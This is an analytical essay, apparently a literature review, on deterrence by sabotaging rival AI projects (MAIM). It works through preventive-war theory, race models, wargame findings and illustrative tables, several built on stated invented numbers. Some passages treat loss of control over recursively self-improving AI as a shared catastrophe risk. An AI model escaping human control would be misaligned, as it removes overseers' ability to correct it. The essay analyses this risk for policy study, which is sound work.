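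Suppose being attacked would do a country 100 units of harm and attacking first would do it 20. If attacking first halved the chance of being attacked, it would reduce the country's expected harm whenever the country put that chance above 40 percent. A government that puts it at 30 percent waits, but it also prepares, perhaps by moving chips to protected sites and putting its cyber forces on alert. The rival notices, raises its own estimate to 45 percent and prepares to attack. The first government sees those preparations and raises its estimate too. Neither wanted a conflict, but each now has real evidence that the other is preparing for one.

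The spiral depends on how much an attack protects the attacker. A nuclear first strike can protect the attacker a great deal, because it may destroy missiles that would otherwise hit the attacker's cities. Wrecking a data center leaves the victim still able to launch missiles and cyberattacks. In the example, an attack that lowered the chance of being attacked by only a tenth would not be worthwhile even if the rival were certain to attack. Sabotaging AI therefore looks less prone to this spiral than a nuclear confrontation between states with vulnerable forces.

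Deterrence by sabotage can still give states reasons to strike first. A country's best AI may be running its cyber defenses or searching for flaws in its rival's software, so an attack on its data centers also weakens its ability to fight. A state with hidden access to a rival's network can lose that access at any time, which tempts it to act before the rival shuts it out. And if the conflict spreads from AI to satellites or command systems, the older reasons for striking first apply again. The danger probably grows as governments move more military work to the data centers that do AI research.

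### Power shifts that a rival can or cannot see

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) gives the best-developed theory of when fear of a rival's growing strength leads to war. Earlier theorists had thought a large and rapid shift in power was enough to cause a preventive war, because the declining state cannot rely on the rising one to keep its promises later and so fights while it still can. Debs and Monteiro point out that most such shifts come from military investments a state chooses to make, such as a nuclear weapons program, rather than from economic growth, which a state can hardly forgo.

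The threat of attack can deter a state from investing in new power. If the investment is perfectly visible, the rival would attack before it paid off, so the state does not invest and there is no war. If the investment can stay hidden, the state may be tempted to present its new power as an accomplished fact. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that the investment exists.

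A small game with invented numbers illustrates the logic. A leader can give up 10 points to bid for dominance, and receives 100 if the bid succeeds. The follower can give up 20 points to attack, which always stops a bid. For simplicity, an attack does the leader no other harm.

| Follower's loss if the bid succeeds | Chance of detecting the bid | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Any | An attack costs more than it saves, so the leader goes ahead and there is no war |
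| 100 | 90 percent or more | The leader holds back, and the follower has no reason to attack |
| 100 | 70 percent | The leader sometimes bids, and the follower sometimes attacks without evidence |

The last case has no settled outcome. If the follower never attacked without evidence, the leader would always bid, since a 30 percent chance of winning 100 outweighs the 10 it gives up to bid. If the follower always attacked, the leader would never bid and the attacks would be pointless. In equilibrium, where neither state can do better by changing its behavior alone, the leader bids about 45 percent of the time. The follower attacks whenever it detects a bid, and two-thirds of the time when it detects nothing. Four in five attacks made without evidence hit a leader that has not bid.

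In this game, war is therefore frequent at a detection rate of 70 percent, which most intelligence services would welcome, and never occurs at 90 percent. The exact threshold depends on the numbers chosen, but the game shows why improving visibility can matter more than making a threat more severe, and why a threat that works well between open rivals can be dangerous when rivals are secretive.

Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely a state is to wage it against a rival that is not arming. The belief a follower needs before it attacks is

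cost of attacking / loss the attack would avert.

In the example, this is 20 percent if an attack averts the whole loss and 40 percent if it averts half. A government with a reliable way to disable a rival's project will therefore attack on weaker evidence than one whose attack might fail. Vulnerability helps deterrence by making a bid less likely to succeed, but it also exposes harmless projects to attack when visibility is poor.

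Debs and Monteiro have used the theory to discuss the causes of the Iraq War, in which the United States attacked without conclusive evidence of weapons programs. Iraq could do little to retaliate against American territory, so before the war a mistaken attack did not look very risky for the United States. A Chinese or American government considering an attack on the other would expect a mistake to be much more dangerous, and should want better evidence.

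The theory is harder to apply to AI than to nuclear weapons because a bid for dominance may not involve a separate decision. If companies gradually reach recursion as they automate more of their research, the shift in power resembles economic growth more than a weapons program, and a government could stop it only by restraining a large part of its technology industry. In that case, the older, more pessimistic theory applies again, in which a declining state fights because its rival cannot promise to stay weak. The case for deterrence is stronger if recursion requires a recognizable choice, such as giving an AI control of most of a company's chips.

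Uncertainty about how power will shift can make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that models of preventive war predict too much of it because they assume states know the shift in advance. Real states have to estimate it from past and present capabilities, and they keep revising their estimates. In the paper's own model, fear of a coming shift still causes wars, but less often.

The same could hold for superintelligence. In the example with 30 percent evidence, a government that sees an even chance of losing 100 or 10 expects to lose 55. An attack that averted the whole loss would save it 16.5, less than the attack's cost of 20, so it waits. Delaney thinks the Chinese establishment may find it hard to take futuristic ideas like decisive strategic advantage seriously. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) cites MAIM as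 an example of hype about military AI and contrasts it with more cautious views. Leaders who share these doubts are less likely to attack by mistake, but also less likely to make the threat MAIM relies on.

### What the formal models find

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries, each of which chooses either a baseline pace of development or an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, c, which represents disasters such as an uncontrolled AI or a war.

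Everything then depends on whether

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while the other stays cautious. If this gain exceeds the shared cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If the shared cost is larger, they are in a coordination game. Mutual caution is then stable, but so is mutual acceleration, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating.

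The study's model uses only symbols. If, for example, A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20 percent, the gain from accelerating alone is 24, and one country's payoffs are as follows.

| What the two countries do | Payoff if the shared cost is 10 | Payoff if the shared cost is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay cautious | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates and the other does not | 74 | 44 |
| The other accelerates and it does not | 26 | −4 |
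| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the real situation is closer to the right-hand column. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer restraint if it could count on the other's. The case for an American race assumes that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that these assumptions also imply a high risk of great-power conflict and of losing control of the AI.

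The RAND study's model does not include sabotage, but it can be used to illustrate what the threat of sabotage might do. Suppose the threat slows any country that accelerates, so that a cautious country's chance of being first rises from 20 to 40 percent. The gain from accelerating alone drops from 24 to 8, which is less than a shared cost of 10, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. The threat can have this effect even if sabotage is not certain. But mutual acceleration remains stable alongside mutual caution, so the two governments would still have to coordinate on caution, and threatening sabotage is an awkward way to build the trust they would need.

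Abraham and colleagues also study a race that lasts for many rounds, in each of which AGI may or may not arrive. Let p be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round. If each country chooses one pace and keeps to it, mutual caution is stable when the extra benefit a cautious country earns per round from ordinary AI exceeds

[(0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c] × (1 − p) / p.

With a shared cost of 10, the term in square brackets is 14. Caution then has to bring an extra benefit of about 1.6 per round if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and 14 if the chance is 50 percent. Restraint is therefore easiest to sustain while AGI still seems distant, which is also when governments feel the least need for it.

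In another version of the model, each country stays cautious until the other accelerates, and then accelerates permanently. The fear of losing years of cooperation can keep both cautious, but only if each can tell when the other has accelerated. The model leaves out some important features of the real race by assuming that both countries have the same payoffs and information, that they choose at the same time, and that one of them is certain to develop AGI.

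*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage as an option in its game, and its results are less encouraging for MAIM. In the simplest version, the United States and China each choose once. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but sabotage is each country's best choice whatever the other does, so both sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only in the last version, which includes the cumulative risks of misuse, proliferation and misaligned AI.

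In Root's opening game, sabotage is an ordinary tool of competition and restraint does not protect a country from it, so the threat gives neither country a reason to slow down. The two RAND studies also differ on the effect of repeated play, which can support cooperation in the earlier study but makes matters worse in Root's. In both, cooperation becomes easier when both governments take the shared dangers of AI seriously.

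Neither study measured its payoffs, which nobody can do yet. In the table above, changing one invented number from 10 to 40 creates a stable way out of a race that had none. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Suppose a weapon costs 1 to build, and a country that gets it first can take 2 from its rival. Each country does better by building, so the decision to build is a prisoner's dilemma. Once both countries have the weapons, deciding whether to use them can be a stag hunt, a game in which mutual restraint is stable. Models like these can show which facts an argument depends on and whether its conclusion follows, but not how likely China is to attack an American data center.

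### What players do in exercises

Exercises with human players fill some of this gap, because people bring their own sense of what a government would do. RAND has run a series of them, called Infinite Potential, in which players decide how they would respond to a crisis involving AGI. Rich Girven reports that in about a year the team ran 52 two-hour sessions with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Each session used one of nine scenarios, so each scenario ran about six times on average. The total of more than 1,400 player hours implies about 13 players a session.

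In Two Moonshots, one of the scenarios in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the players' advice to the US government depended on how much time they thought it had. Participants who believed AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This finding fits the theory of preventive war, in which a larger expected loss justifies acting on weaker evidence. It also suggests that the fear of losing could weaken the checks that might catch a false alarm.

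Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, has a longer record. Its facilitators identified 12 groups of recurring storylines, strategies and player behavior in 43 games over four years. They consider cooperation a major challenge, and think AI can be dramatically destabilizing well before it becomes radically transformative. If they are right, a crisis could begin over AI far short of the red line. But these conclusions come from what the facilitators remember and find important, and the facilitators also help shape the games.

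The two exercises that Abecassis describes in MIRI's essay are the most directly about sabotage. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other and both kept racing, so the expectation of sabotage evidently did not stop them. It might have made them more careful, but showing that would require comparable games without sabotage.

Small samples limit what anyone can infer, even if the games are realistic. If sabotage ended the race in neither of two independent games, it could still end the race in up to 78 percent of all such games, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If it ended the race in none of 43 independent games, that upper limit would fall to about 7 percent. More games would narrow the range, but they would not correct a mistake that all of them share, such as rules that make sabotage weaker than it would really be.

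Players also know that nobody will die if they choose badly, and a two-hour session leaves little time for the months of doubt and bureaucratic argument that would precede a real attack. Exercises are most useful for finding moves and misunderstandings that a formal model leaves out. The advice to skip normal procedures is a good example, since none of the models above includes such procedures.

### Giving states less reason to strike

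Two of the analysts who wrote the first RAND critique have since helped to develop alternatives. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race is dangerous for the United States because each side expects the winner's advantage to be overwhelming and permanent. They want the country to be able to survive the transition to AGI whatever course it takes, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's rapidly improving AI weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it, and it draws on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

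The Rideout strategy changes a different part of the attacker's calculation than MAIM does, by reducing the loss that an attack would avert. Suppose a government sees a 30 percent chance that a threat is real, the loss would be 100, and attacking has a cost of 20. An attack that averts the whole loss saves an expected 30, so it is worthwhile. If good defenses halve the loss to 50, the same attack saves only 15, and the government does better to wait and find out whether the threat is real. A state that is behind in AI but confident in its defenses would also feel less need to race.

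However, the United States can do this only for itself. American resilience gives Washington less reason to attack China, but it does not make China less afraid of American superintelligence. It may make matters worse for China, since a more resilient American AI industry is harder to sabotage. A government therefore could not fully follow both this strategy and MAIM's advice to leave projects exposed. China's motive for an attack would weaken only if China had its own defenses against American AI and the United States did not undermine them.

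Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* addresses this by making the effort mutual. Mazarr worries about what the United States or China might do if it thought the other was on the verge of superintelligence, and proposes restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Restraint can shrink the coming shift in power, assurance can make each side less likely to believe the other is bidding for dominance, and resilience reduces the harm a mistaken belief would do. If assurance lowered the estimated chance of a bid from 30 to 15 percent, an attack would avert an expected loss of 15 and would no longer be worthwhile. If resilience also halved the loss, an attack would avert only 7.5.

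Assurance is difficult because it has to persuade a frightened government. Hendrycks and Khoja expect wary rivals to reject a voluntary halt unless someone can detect and stop violations. Mazarr's approach needs much of the same verification as MAIM, but it could tolerate more mistakes, because a state that can withstand a rival's breakthrough does not have to detect every one. Like Mazarr, MAIM's supporters want talks, inspections and agreed limits. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the threat of sabotage makes these easier or harder to achieve.

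Resilience might also weaken the belief that coming second is fatal. RAND argues in a separate 2026 analysis that firms or nations that lose the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead in the longer competition that follows if they are even modestly better at managing risks and recovering from disruption. This is plausible if advanced AI spreads and causes accidents that every country has to deal with, but much less so if the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage within months and uses it to disable its rivals. The governments most inclined to attack are those that expect that kind of victory, and they would want to see working defenses, including nuclear forces that superintelligence could not disarm, before they decided it was safe to wait.

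## Whether all four conditions can hold at once

MAIM requires visible projects, vulnerable projects, a moderate takeoff, and a small lead that could become a large capability gap. These conditions are consistent if they can all hold in at least one possible situation, but that would show only that a threat of sabotage could work. They are robust if they hold in a wide range of situations and continue to hold as AI advances. A government that relies on the threat for its security needs the conditions to be robust, because it cannot know in advance how fast AI will improve or how far ahead the leader will be.

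### Four combinations of lead and speed

Two tests combine the earlier results. The capability gap a rival expects must be large enough to provoke sabotage, and the rival must be able to react within the warning window. Visibility and vulnerability affect the reaction time, since a rival that can see little of a project notices its progress late, and a well-protected project takes longer to disable.

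Suppose, for illustration, that a rival needs six months to react and would turn to sabotage if it expected the leader to be ahead by two years of progress at the pace before research sped up. The gap in progress is the lead in time multiplied by the speedup of the leader's research.

| Leader's lead | Speedup of its research | Gap the rival expects | Warning window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
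| 6 months | 1.5 times | 9 months | 40 months | No motive for sabotage |
| 6 months | 5 times | 30 months | 12 months | Passes both tests |
| 6 months | 50 times | 25 years | About 1 month | Sabotage comes too late |
| 1 month | 5 times | 5 months | 12 months | No motive for sabotage |

The case that passes both tests shows that all four conditions can hold at once. It is also not far-fetched, since its six-month lead is close to the average American lead since 2023, and its fivefold speedup is half the one Hendrycks and colleagues use to illustrate a recursion.

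If rivals have no motive for sabotage, the threat of it fails, but they also need it less because no country is about to dominate the others. They would still need it mainly if the leader were about to lose control of its AI. The fiftyfold speedup is much more dangerous because the rival has a strong motive for sabotage but no time to carry it out.

Even then, the leader takes a risk. Hendrycks and colleagues sketch the possible outcomes of an American project to build superintelligence. In one, which they classify as escalation, the project outpaces China before anyone sabotages it and keeps control of the recursion, but produces neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. China would be far behind and badly frightened, but would still have its nuclear weapons. A leader that hopes to outrun sabotage therefore has to be confident that its research will not stall halfway.

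### How wide the workable range is

The warning windows in the table assume that the leader needs five more years' worth of progress, at the old pace, after its rivals can recognize the recursion. At five times the old pace, this takes 12 months. The threat then works only if

intolerable gap / lead ≤ speedup ≤ progress still needed / reaction time.

With a six-month lead, the speedup has a lower limit of 24 / 6 = 4, below which the rival has too little to fear, and an upper limit of 60 / 6 = 10, above which it is too late. Changing a single assumption moves these limits.

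| Change to the example | Speedups at which the threat works |
|---|---|
| No change | 4 to 10 |
| The lead is 12 months | 2 to 10 |
| The lead is 3 months | 8 to 10 |
| The lead is 2 months | None |
| The rival can react in 2 months | 4 to 30 |
| The rival needs 12 months to react | 4 to 5 |
| The rival recognizes the recursion two years' worth of progress late | 4 to 6 |
| The rival tolerates a gap of up to four years | 8 to 10 |
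| The rival can steal and use each new model within a month | None |

Reaction time makes the largest difference, which supports preparing well in advance. In the last row, monthly thefts would hold the gap to ten months even at a tenfold speedup, so the best possible access to a rival's project can remove the motive for sabotaging it.

Several published forecasts fall outside the range or on its edge. At the average lead, Davidson's two- to threefold speedup gives a gap too small to provoke sabotage in this example. The tenfold speedup forecast by Hendrycks and colleagues is at the upper limit. Altman's decade of research in a month is far too fast for a rival to respond.

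Someone who does not know which forecast to believe might roughly assume that the speedup is between one and 100, with the chances spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that it is as likely to be below ten as above it. The chance that it falls between four and ten is then about 20 percent. If the rival can react in two months instead of six, the range widens and the chance rises to 44 percent. These figures assume that sabotage in time always succeeds. If the rival notices and disables only 72 percent of bids, as in an earlier example, the chances fall to 14 and 32 percent.

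Fear of an uncontrolled AI would widen the range, because it gives rivals a motive for sabotage even when the gap is small. If they would act on that fear at any speedup, the lower limit disappears and the 20 percent rises to 50 percent. But the leader would also have reason to fear an uncontrolled AI and might then accept restrictions without any threat.

Both governments also have to reach roughly the same estimate. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so governments are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. If China expects a fivefold speedup while the United States expects a threefold one, China foresees a gap of 30 months and prepares to attack. The United States foresees a gap of only 18 months,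 sees no reason why anyone would risk a war over it, and so does not believe China's threat, even though it is real.

A smaller prize for the winner leaves less room for sabotage but makes voluntary restraint easier. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that can each race or pause. As the winner's advantage shrinks, a lower cost of losing control is enough to make a mutual pause stable. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also helps, because neither side is sure that anyone can win. If both are certain that it is possible and neither worries much about catastrophe, the laggard becomes desperate and the frontrunner overconfident. Threats of sabotage therefore suit different situations from voluntary pauses, since a rival has a motive to carry them out only when a great deal is at stake.

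### How long the range stays open

A threat that works at first may later stop working. If a red line forbids fully autonomous research, companies can still move closer to superintelligence by improving their AI with permitted methods, so a state that crosses the line later has less far to go.

In the example, a recursion would have to supply 60 months' worth of progress, and each year of permitted progress at the old pace reduces that by 12 months. The highest speedup at which a rival could still react in time therefore falls from ten to eight after one year, six after two and four after three. Four is also the lower limit, so the range closes then. Halving the reaction time to three months delays this by only one year.

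Permitted progress may also be faster than the old pace. METR found roughly twice the old pace at Anthropic with people still directing the research, and at that rate the range would close in 18 months. For MAIM to last for years, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope, the red line in this example would have to move earlier as AI improved, or AI-assisted research would also have to slow down.

The other conditions are likely to weaken over the same period. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes visibility and the potential for sabotage as high for as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that both could change. It also raises the question of whether repeated sabotage would remain possible, since each side could strengthen its defenses until the other had no way left to sabotage it. A rival that lost its hidden access to a project and needed 12 months to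 react would have almost no workable range even at the start.

Governments might tolerate only a smaller gap once AI was designing weapons, which could have the opposite effect. If the intolerable gap fell to one year, the range in the example would stay open for four years instead of three.

### Strikes that work best before there is evidence

Attacks on chip factories cause the longest delays when a project is still years from having the compute it needs. That is also when an attacker must destroy the fewest data centers. But at that stage the project looks like any other AI company, and its own leaders may not have decided to attempt a recursion.

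The table uses invented probabilities to show how this could affect a government's decision. A rival's successful bid for dominance would cause the government 100 units of harm, and attacking would cause it 20.

| When the attack comes | Chance that the project is a real bid | Share of the harm an attack would avert | Expected harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years before superintelligence | 15 percent | 80 percent | 12 |
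| One year before | 40 percent | 55 percent | 22 |
| Two months before | 90 percent | 15 percent | 13.5 |

Attacking is worthwhile only a year before superintelligence. If an attack caused 25 units of harm instead of 20, it would not be worthwhile at any date, and the government would let an almost certain bid go ahead. The government would also have trouble knowing how far away superintelligence was, since informed people's forecasts moved by about a year within three months in 2026.

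The conflict between acting early enough and having enough evidence is strongest for missile strikes. A state needs much less evidence to justify a low-cost measure. If the early action in the table cost five units instead of 20, it would be worthwhile even at a 15 percent chance of a real bid. In its essay, MIRI asks why states do not already threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects "beyond export controls". American export controls reduce China's future compute without any proof that a Chinese company plans a recursion, and at a cost Washington accepts. China has no equally good way to reduce America's supply of chips, so this early, low-cost option is mostly available to the leader.

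A state can also prepare its sabotage early. If it has planted a flaw in a rival's power equipment, for example, it can wait until the evidence is strong and still cause damage. But the rival may find the flaw in the meantime, and the state cannot test it very often without revealing it.

War also lowers the barriers to an attack. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, most historical sabotage took place in wartime, including the Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear program. Delaney notes that attacks on American AI would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. Both governments would then need less evidence to justify an attack. But MAIM's supporters want the threat of sabotage to prevent a war, and that threat would be most believable after a war had started.

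### Sabotage that puts the attacker ahead

The strike model's delay of one to five years is longer than the American lead over China, which is a matter of months. An attack that set American AI back by two years would therefore put China 18 months ahead if Chinese companies kept up their usual pace.

The next table starts with an American lead of six months and assumes that whichever country leads can speed up its research fivefold.

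| Delay to the American project | Who leads afterward | Gap after a recursion |
|---|---|---|
| None | United States by 6 months | 30 months |
| 6 months | Neither | None |
| 12 months | China by 6 months | 30 months |
| 24 months | China by 18 months | 7 years and 6 months |

If both governments consider a two-year gap intolerable, a one-year delay gives the United States the same motive for sabotage that China had before, and a two-year delay gives it a motive three times as strong. For neither country to face an intolerable gap, the delay has to be between about one and 11 months, or between about four and eight months at a tenfold speedup.

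This helps the case for MAIM, because an attack does not have to cause the years of delay that critics consider so difficult to achieve. A series of cyberattacks might be enough. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, but an attacker that wanted a six-month delay would not need to hit that many. The delay would be hard to control, however, because nobody can yet predict the effect of a cyberattack on a project to within a few months. An attacker that feared for its survival would probably choose too much damage over too little.

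China's dependence on American models would limit its lead. If half of its progress comes from American work, it would make only a year's progress during a two-year American delay and end up six months ahead instead of 18. The United States would still face a gap of 30 months after a Chinese recursion.

The United States would therefore have good reason to strike back. If it also delayed China by two years, both countries would have lost two years and the United States would regain its original six-month lead. If it delayed China by three years, the United States would be 18 months ahead, and China would have been better off not attacking.

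China can foresee this, which could deter it from attacking. The American government can foresee it too, and might conclude that it can safely race. But if both governments expect a race to end in a ruinous exchange that benefits neither, both may prefer to stop. The same expectations can lead to a standstill or a race, depending on which government thinks the other will back down.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that might lead states to attack over AGI. A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. MAIM relies on attacks to prevent a monopoly, the less likely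 kind. If sabotage gave the attacker a large lead, that country could later have the stronger reason to attack, to keep its rival from catching up.

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War balance was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on states always being ready to strike first. In an earlier critique, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

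An attack could lead to a standstill if the attacker also stopped its own project. Delaney thinks that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own. But if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own project in exchange for an American slowdown. In the example with a 12-month delay, China could catch up in the first six months and then pause for six. The two countries would be level when American research resumed, so neither would have a lead to turn into dominance.

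This would require China to give up an advantage it had just risked a war for, and to prove that it had done so. American spies would have to confirm the pause inside Chinese companies, which are harder to penetrate than American ones. Without that confirmation, the United States would have to assume that China was using its six months to pull ahead.

Repeated attacks are therefore at least as plausible as a lasting standstill. They might still slow both countries down, as mutual sabotage did in the exercises described by Abecassis. For someone who mainly wants more time for safety research, that could be better than an unrestrained race. But the strike model's author expects a country under attack to disperse its AI projects to protected sites, put them under military or intelligence control and prioritize powerful new capabilities. Much of the extra time would then go to winning the conflict.

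### Speed as both a motive and a deadline

Faster research makes the expected gap larger and the warning window shorter. Assuming a constant speedup obscures how closely these effects follow each other, because a recursion might start slowly and then accelerate.

In the earlier example, the leader is six months ahead and needs five years' worth of progress to reach superintelligence. If its research starts at twice the old pace and doubles in speed after each year's worth of progress, it gets there in a little under 12 months. The capability gap grows to one year by month six and two years by month ten. A rival that waited until the gap was intolerable would have about seven weeks left before the leader reached superintelligence.

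If the rival needs six months to react, it has to begin about five and a half months into the recursion, when research is only twice as fast as before and the gap is just under a year. A project whose pace then holds steady or gradually slows would look the same on that date, but neither would open a two-year gap over a follower that copied it six months later. If continued acceleration, a steady pace and a slowdown are equally likely, two out of three attacks made at the deadline would hit a project that would not have become intolerable.

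The time available may be even shorter. Mazarr points out that if a country reached superintelligence before its rival attacked, it could use it to block the attack. An AI that could find every intruder in a company's network would close the window for cyberattacks even if it had not yet designed any weapons. The leader needs to be able to defend itself before it can dominate anyone, and each month of a recursion would bring it closer to having that defense.

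Fear can make a government react faster, as it did for the players in Predd and colleagues' exercise who wanted to bypass the usual procedures. A government that decides in a week instead of a month is more likely to act in time but less likely to discover that the alarm is false. Rendall and colleagues argue that fear of a disarming first strike might make states quick to use force in a crisis, even if the fear were unjustified.

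Mazarr thinks this danger is unlikely to arise because superintelligence will come in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so there will be no single moment when one country can impose its will on the rest. Mazarr argues that biology and strategic decisions are too complex for intelligence alone to master quickly, and that new discoveries need years of testing and manufacturing before they are useful. Mazarr also cites reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden strategic defeat.

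If this is right, MAIM fails because countries have no motive to sabotage each other's AI projects, and the failure does little harm. The evidence from 2026 supports only part of the argument. AI was much better at programming than at choosing what to study. But the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, and by November the forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Uneven progress can also be dangerous, because a country that fell behind only in finding submarines or breaking into military networks could still be in great danger.

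### Red lines at chips and data centers

Abecassis proposes avoiding most of these problems by drawing the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centers. Deterrence would then prevent countries from developing advanced AI at all, rather than serve as a last-minute attempt to stop them.

This would solve the timing problem and remove the upper limit on the speedup. If an ordinary data center takes 18 months to build and a rival notices when construction starts, the rival gets 18 more months of warning. In the table's case of a fiftyfold speedup, it would have about 19 months instead of one, so a rival that needed six months to react could easily act in time.

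An earlier line would also be much easier to monitor, since large data centers and chip factories are hard to hide. Building a forbidden factory would itself be the violation, so the evidence would appear earlier, when sabotage does the most damage.

The drawback Abecassis names, a delay to the other benefits of advanced AI, is large. The chips that could run a recursion are also used to answer customers' questions and to help scientists and programmers, and the largest companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on them. A red line against recursion would let most of this work continue, while a red line at chips would stop a great deal of harmless work because it applies regardless of how the chips are used.

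Moving the line earlier would make a rival more able to act, but it would also make the threat harder to believe, because the rival would be less willing to carry it out. Suppose only one large data center in 20 would ever be part of a bid for dominance. Attacking one would then avert an expected loss of five units but cause a loss of 20. Few people would expect a government to risk war over an unfinished building, even if it said it would.

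An agreement could restore some of that willingness. MIRI's essay opens with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international moratorium on frontier AI, under which member countries would be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

Under such an agreement, a member that secretly built a large data center would be breaking a promise, which is evidence of its intentions. If half of the violators were seeking dominance, an attack that prevented the whole loss would save an expected 50 units and would be worth carrying out. But the members would have to reach the agreement first, and the threat of attack would then enforce it.

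The two countries would also have to decide how much compute each could keep. American companies own about five times as much as China. A freeze would make that advantage permanent, while an equal limit would require the United States to give up most of its chips. Wildeford and Delaney object that even ordinary MAIM would lock in the current balance of power, and that the United States may not want to give up a possible bid for dominance. Drawing the line at chips would force the United States to make that choice explicitly and immediately.

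Waiting has made the proposal harder to carry out. If compute at the largest site has doubled every seven months, it has grown about sevenfold since Abecassis wrote in April 2025. A ban on new chips would do little if the existing ones were already enough for a recursion. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that data centers and chip factories could be dismantled, much as countries destroyed ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It adds that if an AI could already automate research, a country might need very little time to break out even with limited compute. Countries might then also have to delete their best models, and inspectors would find it very hard to confirm that no copy remained.

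Better algorithms would also keep weakening a limit on compute. The limit would slow research on algorithms but not stop it, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

### What Delaney's estimate covers

Delaney's estimate that MAIM has about a one in four chance of coming about is the product of three probabilities:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent.

The 70 percent chance that China fears disempowerment covers both its motive and whether it would see what was happening in time. The first 60 percent, the chance that China acts effectively, combines its willingness to attack with the vulnerability of American projects. The second 60 percent is the chance that the United States then backs down.

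Delaney describes the premises as largely independent, but their probabilities can be multiplied even if they aren't, as long as each probability assumes the earlier premises hold. The 60 percent chance that the United States backs down should then cover only cases where China has attacked. Those cases may not be typical, because China is more likely to attack when it expects the United States to back down.

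Suppose the United States would back down in 60 percent of cases, and China attacks effectively in 80 percent of those cases and 30 percent of the others. China then attacks effectively in 60 percent of all cases, the United States backs down after 80 percent of those attacks, and the joint estimate rises to 34 percent. The correlation could also be negative. An attack severe enough to set the United States back six months might make Americans too angry to compromise, especially during a war over Taiwan. If the United States backed down after only 40 percent of such attacks, the joint estimate would fall to 17 percent. If the overall probabilities of an effective attack and of the United States backing down are both 60 percent, the joint estimate could be anywhere from 14 to 42 percent, depending on how the two are correlated.

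Takeoff speed also links the premises, but it changes the joint estimate less. Suppose takeoff is equally likely to be moderate or fast. China fears disempowerment in 50 percent of the moderate cases and 90 percent of the fast ones. It can act effectively in 85 percent of the moderate cases and 35 percent of the fast ones. The averages are still 70 and 60 percent, and the joint estimate drops from 25 to 22 percent.

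The definition of success matters more than either adjustment. Taken literally, the second premise requires attacks that cause a six-month delay, so the estimate leaves out the best case, in which the threat alone keeps everyone from racing. Delaney notes that if the United States expected to be attacked and to back down, it might do best not to race visibly. Counting such cases would raise the estimate.

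A stricter definition would lower the 25 percent estimate. Six months is enough to erase the present lead but not to provide the years that Hendrycks and Khoja want. Delaney treats whether the arrangement would last as a separate question that depends on verification. If it had an even chance of lasting until governments agreed on something better, the estimate would fall to about 13 percent.
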